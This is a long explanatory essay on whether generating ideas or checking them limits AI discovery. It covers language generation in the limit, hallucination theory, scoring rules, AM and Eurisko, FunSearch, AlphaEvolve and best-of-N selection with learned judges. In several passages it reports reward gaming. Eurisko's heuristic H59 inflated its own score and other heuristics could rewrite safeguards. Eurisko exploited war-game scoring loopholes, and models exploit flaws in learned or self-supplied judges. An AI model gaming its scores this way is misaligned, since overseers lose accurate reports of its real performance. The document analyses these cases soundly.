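Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set this up as a game. A *language* here means any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences, all correct proofs in some formal system, or all multiples of 3. The generator has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the generator outputs a string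 and gets no feedback on whether it is valid. The generator wins if, from some step onwards, every output is a string of the target that the adversary hasn't shown yet. This step can come arbitrarily late, and the generator doesn't have to detect it.

An older, similar problem is to identify which language the adversary picked. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that no method can always do this, even for quite simple lists of candidates. Dana Angluin later described exactly which lists do allow it, and they are very limited. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating is much easier, because a single algorithm wins the game for every list of candidates.

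At step t, the algorithm takes the first t candidates and drops any that lack a string the adversary has shown. A surviving candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every survivor before it on the list. The algorithm then outputs a new string from the last critical candidate. Smaller candidates are safer, because if one language lies inside another, a string from the smaller one is valid whichever of the two is the target.

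Suppose candidate n is the set of all multiples of n and the target is the multiples of 3.

| Step | Adversary shows | Survivors among the first t | Last critical candidate | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 36 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

At step 3 the multiples of 3 are still a candidate, but they aren't critical because they don't all lie inside the multiples of 2. At step 4 the number 3 rules out the multiples of 2, and from then on the algorithm outputs only multiples of 3. It still can't rule out that the target is all the whole numbers, but its outputs would be valid then too.

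The general proof, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises in a few lines, follows the same pattern. Only finitely many candidates come before the target on the list. Any that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some string that the adversary must eventually show, so it drops out. Once these are gone, the target is always critical, and any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of it.

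This seems to conflict with Sutton's principle that a system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify it, because the algorithm verifies none of its outputs, yet after some point they are all correct. A user would still need a checker to find out whether the mistakes had stopped.

### How playing safe costs breadth

The algorithm can end up producing only a tiny part of the target. Suppose the first candidate is the set of all positive whole numbers. For each m, another candidate contains the numbers from 1 to m and, above m, only the powers of ten. The target is the first candidate, but the adversary shows powers of ten nearly all the time and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on only at long intervals.

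Once the adversary has shown the numbers up to 4, the candidate with m = 4 is the last critical one. Its only unseen members are powers of ten, so the algorithm outputs one. When 5 appears, the algorithm moves to m = 5 and again outputs powers of ten. Every output is valid, but only seven of the first million numbers are powers of ten.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this pattern and compared it with two familiar faults of AI systems. Early on, the algorithm outputs invalid strings, which resembles hallucination. Later, its output may come from a smaller and smaller part of the target, which resembles *mode collapse*, where a system produces only a few of the kinds of output it should. They asked whether every solution must lose breadth in this way.

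Two groups soon proved that some loss is unavoidable if breadth means covering everything. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replaced the adversary with random draws from the target. They call a generator consistent if the chance that it can output anything invalid, or anything from its training data, falls to zero as the training data grows. It has breadth if the chance that it can output *every* unseen string of the target rises to one. They proved that if Gold's identification problem is unsolvable for a list of candidates, as it is for most interesting lists, no generator in a very large class can have both properties. The class includes any system that writes one token at a time, as language models do. Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings doesn't help, at least if its range of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

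In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) studied a slightly weaker requirement, which they call *exhaustive generation*, and proved an impossibility result that covers every kind of generator. The examples stop at some point, after which the generator continues alone and may output only finitely many invalid strings. The examples and all its outputs, from before and after that point, must together cover the whole target.

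Their counterexample uses whole numbers, including negative ones. One candidate contains all of them. Of the others, candidate 0 contains every number from 0 up, candidate 1 every number from −1 up, candidate 2 every number from −2 up, and so on. The adversary starts by listing 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the target were candidate 0. Because the target may be candidate 0, a successful generator must at some point settle on a plan that includes at most finitely many numbers below 0. The adversary then shows −1 and continues as if the target were candidate 1, until the generator's plan includes at most finitely many numbers below −1. It repeats this for each candidate in turn, forever. This lists every whole number, so the target is the complete set. But the generator's plan left out infinitely many negative numbers at infinitely many points, so it failed.

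The result depends on the exact definition of breadth. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and every set formed by removing a single integer. No method can identify the target. But a generator that ignores the examples and lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on makes at most one mistake and eventually lists every member of the target, so it passes Charikar and Pabbaraju's test. No generator passes the stricter test of Kalavasis and colleagues on these candidates.

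### How much a generator can cover

Covering the whole target is a strong requirement. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked instead what fraction a generator can cover. They put the target's strings in a fixed order and look at the share of the first N that the generator ever outputs. The *lower density* is the limit inferior of this share as N grows, roughly the lowest level the share keeps returning to. In the powers-of-ten example, the original algorithm's lower density is zero.

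They found an algorithm that always wins the game and has a lower density of at least 1/8. Seven months later Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised this to 1/2, which is the best possible. The adversary can get to half the strings before the generator does by always showing the first one on the list that neither player has produced. This limit comes from the rules of the game, so it would apply even if the generator knew the target. If the generator could output nine strings for every example, the limit would be 90%.

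The powers-of-ten example shows how a generator can take risks without making mistakes forever. Each time the adversary shows a number that rules out the current small candidate, the generator can make one guess outside the next small candidate. For example, it guesses 3 after the adversary shows 2, and 5 after the adversary shows 4. If the target is one of the small candidates, the adversary eventually stops showing numbers that rule out the current candidate, so the generator stops making bad guesses. If the target is all the whole numbers, the adversary keeps showing such numbers, and the generator guesses about half of the whole numbers. The general proof is much harder because candidates can nest inside one another in far more complicated ways.

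This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which concern what the generator could produce if the examples stopped now. Density counts everything it outputs over an endless game in which new examples keep correcting it. Kleinberg and Wei also found that if an algorithm must name a candidate to generate from at each step, then for some lists the best it can do is alternate forever between the whole target and vanishingly sparse parts of it.

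Training data is usually incomplete, so Kleinberg and Wei also let the adversary hide part of the target. If the part it shows has lower density α, the generator can still achieve α/2, which is again the best possible.

A generator might cover half of a language overall and still leave out an entire subject. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore measures breadth within every large region of the language. By this measure, no generator can guarantee more than zero coverage for some lists of candidates. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, worked out exactly how much local coverage a generator can achieve when the strings lie along a line. They also found that when strings are laid out in two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text, the best generator for one possible target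 may have to do worse on another. Its designer therefore has to choose which targets matter most.

Tolerating some errors forever doesn't remove the conflict either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and density, some list of candidates allows that combination but no stricter one. It is still unknown when accepting a higher error rate allows more breadth.

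All these results are about validity, and a valid string may be worthless. A generator that outputs 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on will never make a mistake or discover anything. In this model, only the ordering of strings can represent their value. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) treats the ordering as specifying which strings are important, but somebody has to supply that ordering.

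The model also assumes that the target is on the generator's list. In science, this would mean already having a list that includes the right theory and only needing to choose it. This assumption rules out the strong form of Wolf's objection, that the decisive concept never appears among an AI model's candidates. The results also assume the worst possible adversary and unlimited time, so they don't predict how often a particular language model will be wrong or repetitive.

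### What negative examples add

The generator in this game receives only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if it also receives examples of *invalid* strings, it can be both consistent and broad for every list of candidates. In the counterexample with negative numbers, an example showing that −8 is invalid would rule out the complete set and every candidate that starts at −8 or below.

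An outside checker that can judge any string makes the problem almost trivial, even for a generator with no skill. The generator could go through all possible strings in order and output the ones that pass. It would never output an invalid string, and it would eventually output every valid one. This result strongly supports the case for checking, but it holds only because the model ignores computing time. Reaching a one-page proof this way would take longer than the age of the universe, so in practice a generator has to propose good candidates early.

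Charikar and Pabbaraju studied a generator that can check, at each step, whether one string it selects belongs to the target. They examined when a fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the target and the order of the examples. For some lists of candidates, a fixed number is enough only if the generator can make these checks. For others, no fixed number is enough even with them.

Kalavasis and colleagues take their result as support for training language models on human feedback, which marks some outputs as bad. The theorem assumes unlimited feedback that is always right, while real feedback is limited and sometimes wrong. A later section covers studies that measured a loss of variety after this kind of training.

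### Why a model that matches its training text makes errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect generating and checking more directly. They show that after the first stage of training, when a language model has learned to match a body of text, it will produce errors even if that text contains none.

Their proof turns the model into a checker. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The test is a mixture, half of it drawn from the training text and half picked at random from E. The checker accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Then

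$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{check}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong and err_check is the share of test strings that the checker gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between how much of the training text the checker accepts and how much of the model's own output it accepts. It should be small after the first stage of training. If it weren't, simply scaling the accepted strings' probabilities up or down would match the text better.

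The checker can make two kinds of mistakes, and both mean that the model produces errors. If the checker accepts a wrong string, the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, so the model outputs it more often than it appears in the random half of the test. If the checker rejects valid text, the model must put about as much probability on rejected strings as the training text does. Very little of this probability can be on valid strings, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on wrong strings. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test.

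Suppose people ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often. It always gives the right date for 600 of them and picks a day at random for the other 400. Each person has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, which are the values of |V| and |E| in the version of the inequality for questions. The checker accepts the 600 correct birthdays but rejects every date for the other 400 people, because the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The checker wrongly rejects 40% of the valid half of the test, so err_check is 20%. Since δ is zero here, the model's error rate must be at least 40% minus 0.3%, or 39.7%. The true rate is 39.9%, slightly below 40% because the random picks are occasionally right.

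If the model answered "I don't know" for those 400 people, it would make no errors. The inequality would still hold because δ would rise to 40%, since the model would abstain in 40% of cases while its training text always gave a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore don't think hallucination is inevitable. They show that a model can't avoid it if the model closely matches its training text and some facts have no pattern to learn from.

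They also estimate how common such facts are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts further terms, which are large for small data sets, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

In this setting, generating is at least as hard as checking, because a model that matches its training text and rarely errs can also be used as a good checker. But the checker is tested on wrong strings picked at random. A model's own mistakes are probably much harder for it to tell from correct strings, and the theorem doesn't show that it can find them.

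Birthdays are also an unusually hopeless case, because a model can't work them out from anything else it knows. Letter counts can be worked out by spelling the word. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the related model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. New ideas in mathematics are more like letter counts than birthdays, since a model can derive them from what it knows and a proof checker can test them.

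An earlier version of the theory, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, fits research even less well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version has no notion of truth apart from the documents. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, so a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

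Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it leaves those blank and 70 on average if it guesses. Its developers can report the higher score as an improvement, even though the model now gives 30 wrong answers on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search fails.

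They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain

$$p - (1 - p) \times \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guesser's average score falls from 70 to 40. With t = 0.9 it costs nine points and the average falls to −200, while the model that leaves blanks still scores 60. The First Proof tests in research mathematics, covered in a later section, also use negative scores.

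A penalty makes abstaining the better choice when an answer is too likely to be wrong, but a model can follow this rule only if it can roughly estimate its chance of being right. OpenAI's plots show that on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

A high threshold would also be a bad rule for research. An idea with a 5% chance of being right may be well worth testing, but a model that must be 90% sure would withhold it, much as the Amsterdam students passed over their most original ideas. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "don't know" are crude categories, and that a model can also hedge or leave out doubtful details. A mathematician who isn't sure of a result can publish it as a conjecture. A model could likewise keep proposing unlikely ideas without presenting them as established,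 provided that its stated confidence helped predict which ones were right.

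## Search with an outside checker: Eurisko, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to use unlikely ideas by letting one program propose them freely while another scores each one. In the first famous attempt, the scores came from rules of thumb rather than an outside checker.

### AM and its rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program that invented mathematical concepts. AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for what to try next. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with rated reasons for doing it, and combined those ratings into a priority. It carried out the top task and added any new tasks that this suggested. Each concept also had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000. Lenat set the starting values by hand. A concept's Worth then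 fell slowly with time and rose whenever the heuristics flagged something interesting about it.

One heuristic was to loosen a condition if ten times as many objects failed it as met it. AM found very few pairs of equal sets, so it loosened "equal" to "has the same length as". Another procedure replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, which made any two lists of the same length identical. This gave AM a way to represent the whole numbers, though Haase points out in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that Lenat, not AM, named the concept "Numbers". AM went on to define multiplication and divisors, and a heuristic about extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors, the primes. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem called Goldbach's conjecture, but it had no means of proving anything.

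AM defined about 200 concepts. Lenat thought 130 were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. The remaining sixty or seventy were "real losers". One of these was an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into an unrelated set. AM also composed "compose" with itself, and then did the same to the result, producing an operation that needs five other operations as input. AM's scoring partly separated the good concepts from the losers, since AM spent about twice as many tasks on the good ones.

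Lenat also ran experiments in which he damaged the scoring or removed a concept:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Start every concept with the same Worth | Mostly the same discoveries, about 3 times slower |
| Pick a random task from the top 20 | About 3 times slower |
| Keep every Worth equal throughout | About 5 times slower, with a growing delay |
| Start with equal Worths, keep every task and pick any at random | At least 100 times slower, mostly worthless concepts |
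| Remove the concept of equality | No numbers |

In the fourth experiment, AM had the same heuristics for proposing ideas but almost no way to choose among them, and its performance collapsed. This supports the view that judging ideas is the bottleneck. The last experiment is evidence against that view, because AM's scoring couldn't make up for one missing idea.

Even undamaged, AM got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. Its heuristics summarised hindsight about familiar mathematics, and Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes its limit to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Haase found a more mechanical fault in the procedure that led to numbers. It could recognise only a few built-in kinds of change to a list and couldn't work on the concepts it produced, so AM used it only once.

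It is also unclear how much of AM's early success came from judgement. Lenat later argued that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, and that Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to one useful definition often produced another. This stopped working when the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. If he was right, AM did well because good ideas were common among its candidates. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure", and the computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

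### Eurisko and the fleet game

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also modify its own heuristics. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth score of 999 because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could rewrite any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat eventually stopped them from changing a small part of it. Another heuristic called for deleting every heuristic that the machine had written, but it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

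Eurisko had a much better checker when Lenat applied it to the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko designed fleets, made them fight in a simulator and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for designing the next fleets. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had played the game before, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

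Lenat helped the program a lot. It ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and said that neither could have won alone.

Lenat considered the fleet game and the design of three-dimensional computer chips Eurisko's most successful applications. In chip design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. In mathematics, Eurisko examined a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, but it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. We can't attribute the difference to the simulators alone, because Lenat thought mathematicians had already made the easy discoveries in those fields.

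### How FunSearch works

Four decades after Eurisko, language models made a far more versatile generator available. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs one with an automatic evaluator. The user supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. Usually the user also writes most of the program and leaves FunSearch to improve one crucial function. The system then repeats the following steps:

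1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first.
2. The language model writes a third version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores the result.
4. The system discards the version if it takes too long, uses too much memory or produces invalid output. Otherwise it stores the version with its score.

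To stop the search from settling on one mediocre approach, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours, it wipes out the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. The language model never changes, but FunSearch gives it better examples as the search goes on.

FunSearch's main test was the *cap set problem*, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line on an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. Lines that wrap around the edges also count. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program then added points in that order. Because the program skipped any point that would complete a line, even a bad function produced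 a valid cap set, though it might be small.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used about a million samples from the language model for their results, and only 4 of 140 runs on this problem reached 512. But every run of a related search improved on the best known lower bound for how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. The first improvement was only from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202, still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

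In that second step, the researchers themselves improved the generator and left the evaluator unchanged. They had found a smaller space in which good candidates were more common. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also credit the decision to search for programs rather than for the sets themselves. The solution behind the 2.2202 bound contains 237,984 vectors, but the program that produces it is only a few lines long. Lenat explained AM in a similar way, saying that short programs happened to be a good place to look.

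### Why the loop helps

FunSearch uses its evaluator to steer the search as well as to pick the winner. The first section's formula for the best of N ideas shows why this can matter so much. With a perfect judge, the best of 1,000 independent candidates is about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. Suppose instead that the 1,000 candidates are split into ten rounds of 100, and each round after the first consists of variations on the previous winner. If the variations are on average as good as their parent and differ as much as the original candidates did, each round adds 2.5 standard deviations, for a total of 25.

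This overstates how well the loop works, because most changes to a good program make it worse and improvements get harder to find. The loop's success also depends on the judge. The forum experiment in the first section used a similar loop, but the model itself did the picking, and no great idea emerged. If a judge's scores are unrelated to quality, repeating the loop only takes the search further in an arbitrary direction.

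### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions to whole programs. As in FunSearch, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and the system prompts language models with earlier programs, runs the new versions and keeps the good ones. AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to make more insightful suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025).

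The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers, called matrices, with 48 multiplications. It also works for complex numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case with 49. Google DeepMind reports that the program changes behind AlphaEvolve's result took 15 successive mutations. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers even when the matrices didn't contain any. The University of Lille catalogue of such algorithms lists a later variant that doesn't need them but still takes 48 multiplications.

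The system also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The Decoder reported that one improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions. Many of the known solutions may already have been the best possible, so the large share of ties doesn't necessarily count against the generator.

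*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source successor to AlphaEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and that it performs well even with freely downloadable models. AlphaEvolve now has practical uses. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to improve a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to software that computes on encrypted data.

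NVIDIA's AVO made a more basic change in March 2026. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes an edit in one go and can't test it first. AVO replaces this step with an *agent*, a model that acts over many steps with tools. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents explains that the agent receives the history of earlier solutions, background knowledge and the scoring function. It can try an edit, diagnose what went wrong and revise it before submitting it. The generator and the checker are harder to separate in AVO, because much of the checking happens while the agent is still forming a candidate.

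### Changing one part at a time

An *ablation* removes or weakens one part of a system to find out how much it contributed. Here it can separate the generator's contribution from the search loop's, because the evaluator stays the same.

Novikov and colleagues tested reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on two tasks, finding matrix multiplication methods and arranging spheres. One version kept the models and the evaluator but prompted the models with the original program every time, so nothing built on earlier successes. It did worse than the full system, which shows that an evaluator helps more when its scores guide later attempts than when it only picks the best of many first attempts. A version that used only a small language model also did worse, which shows that the quality of the generator still matters even with a good evaluator.

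FunSearch depended less on its model than AlphaEvolve did. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower, better one, and found that their results weren't very sensitive to the choice as long as the model had learned from enough code. They think the model knew little about the problems and mainly supplied varied, working programs with an occasional interesting idea. AlphaEvolve's tasks required changes to much larger programs, which may be why a stronger model helped more there. If so, the model matters less when people have already done more of the work of setting up the problem.

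A much cruder generator does make progress much slower. In one of Eurisko's other projects, simulated animals competed and the fittest reproduced. Lenat saw almost no progress when mutations were random, but rapid progress when heuristics guided them, for example by changing traits together that had previously improved together. In both cases the simulation judged the animals by survival, so the improvement came from better proposals. Language models have a similar advantage over older evolutionary programs, which made random edits or relied on experts to design suitable ones for each problem.

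The design of the loop matters too. *CodeEvolve* reports better results than two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matched settings and budgets. These experiments don't support the claim that checking is the only bottleneck, because even with an exact score, researchers gained from better models, better ways of representing the problem and better use of earlier attempts. All these gains depended on the score, though, because without it the systems would have had no way to choose which programs to build on.

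### When the score is missing or wrong

Very few questions come with such a score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast, when it shows *how much* better one attempt is than another, and when people can isolate the part of the program that needs improving. They give theorem proving as a poor fit, because a proof checker such as Lean normally accepts or rejects a proof without giving partial credit. Other methods have since made a great deal of progress with that kind of checker, as a later section describes.

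Someone also has to write the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to discover the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing early results. Much of the judgement in such a project goes into the evaluator before the successful run begins, and how long that took can be easy to overlook when the final search is fast.

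A working evaluator can still reward the wrong thing. In Eurisko's war game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship at full strength. Lenat acknowledged that most of Eurisko's findings were loopholes of this kind, with little application to real naval design. Despite their high scores, they were nonsense as lessons about warships, though they were good ideas for winning under the tournament's rules.

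Testing the winner on new examples can catch some failures of this kind. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and its developers tested these on problems not used in the search. On the largest set of standard test problems, its rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the usual method, even though the search had used only much smaller problems. This is good evidence that the rule hadn't merely exploited quirks of the training examples. But new battles wouldn't have exposed Eurisko's crew trick, because every battle used the same faulty rule. Finding that error requires a comparison with real ships or a person who knows something about them.

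A simulator also limits what a search can discover. Lenat remarked that a program experimenting in a Newtonian simulator might find Newton's laws but could never find Einstein's. This partly supports Wolf, who thinks AI lacks the ability to question the accepted framework. But here the limit comes from the checker, because even if a generator proposed relativity by chance, the simulator would reject it.

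Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves or their output, rank checkers by reliability:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers
2. Running the output, for example with software tests
3. Learned judges, such as a second language model
4. The model's own confidence or agreement with itself

They observe that systems with more reliable checkers have improved more, and they place FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in the top two levels. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". The pattern could have other causes. Mathematics and programming have the best checkers, but they also tend to have clearly stated goals and plenty of training material, so systems might do better there even with equally good checkers elsewhere. Changing only the checker, the most direct of the four tests in the first section,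 would give better evidence.

Chen and colleagues also point out that their ranking takes the goal as given. A system with a perfectly reliable checker could keep getting better at answering a question that is no longer worth asking.

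## Language models choosing among and correcting their own answers

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve could discard bad candidates because a program scored every one. Most questions people ask a language model have no such program. The model can still generate many answers and choose one, or review a single answer and try to correct it. Researchers have tested both methods, and the results directly measure how well these models judge answers without an external score.

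### Right answers that nobody picks

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. They wanted the coverage, or pass@k, for each number of attempts k. Instead of drawing new samples for every k, they drew N samples per problem once and counted the right ones, C. The chance that k of those samples, picked at random, include a right one is

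$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

and coverage is the average of this over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain only wrong answers. If 2 samples out of 10 are right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is about 53%.

Coverage kept growing with the number of samples for nearly every model. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects, a DeepSeek model resolved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best system of the time managed 43% in a single attempt. The projects' own tests identified the working fixes, so higher coverage meant more solved problems. (The tests weren't perfect. For 11.3% of the issues, they could give different verdicts on the same fix.)

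The mathematics problems had no tests to run. On a benchmark called MATH, coverage for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the final answer: picking the most common one, picking the one rated highest by a *reward model* (a separate model trained to rate answers), and taking a vote weighted by those ratings. The largest improvement any method made with the extra 9,900 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

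Voting stalls when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer in 1% of samples and the same wrong answer in 30%, drawing more samples only makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer. A good reward model could have picked out the rare right answer, but this one mostly didn't.

Some of the unpicked right answers may have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 right answers to problems from GSM8K, an easier set, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. But on the harder MATH problems, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got at least one right answer on 0.27% of problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. It seems unlikely to have understood most of the problems it got right.

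### Combining weak judges

Better judges can recover many of these answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language models acting as judges. They drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared ways of choosing one, averaging the results over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

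| Way of choosing | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Ask the same model to check its answers | about 68% |
| Average the scores of ten top reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 91.9% |

Averaging the judges barely helped, because some were much worse than others. Weaver gives more weight to the reliable ones, and it estimates their reliability mostly from how often they agree. For example, suppose three judges make independent mistakes and are equally likely to be wrong about good and bad answers. A agrees with B on 74% of answers and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 62%. If each does better than chance, their accuracies must be 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C, which can be worked out without knowing which answers were right. Weaver's actual calculation allows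 each judge different error rates on good and bad answers, and it uses known answers for about 1% of the questions.

This is the most direct test in the first section, because the generator stayed the same and only the checker improved. Weaver gained 19.3 of the 23.5 points between the first answer and perfect choice. Selection was therefore a much bigger limit than generation on these benchmarks, although the result somewhat overstates the difference because three of the four are multiple choice, and a hundred attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess. Weaver's verdicts also come from dozens of other models, so it isn't an example of self-checking, and asking Llama to check its own work gained nothing.

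Weaver did worse on the AIMO 2024 competition problems, where right answers were much rarer. The arithmetic in the first section predicts this, and good new research ideas are likely to be rarer still.

### How more searching can fool a judge

A learned judge can also make a system worse as the search grows, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Suppose one in every thousand sampled answers is wrong but exploits a flaw in the judge and scores higher than any right answer. The system will submit such an answer whenever the batch contains one. With ten samples the chance of that is 1%, so a small trial would probably miss the flaw. With 1,000 samples the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. The judge in the first section that looked only at a program's surface features failed in this way.

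A learned judge's errors matter much more when a model is trained against it than when it only picks among samples, because once the judge wrongly gives an answer a high score, training makes similar answers more common. Chen and colleagues report that models that supply their own rewards learn to exploit flaws in their own judgement.

Using several judges helps, since a bad answer then gets through only if most of them misjudge it. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added judge helped less, because judges tend to share the same biases on hard questions. Majority voting filters out a bad answer that appears only once, but it also filters out a brilliant answer that appears only once.

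### What a model gains from its own judgement

The *generation–verification gap* measures how much a model gains by filtering its own answers with its own judgement. Suppose its answers to a question are right with probability p. When it checks them, it accepts right answers at a rate a and wrong answers at a rate f, its false acceptance rate. If it throws away the answers it rejects, its gain in accuracy on that question is

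$$\text{gap} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-f)}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

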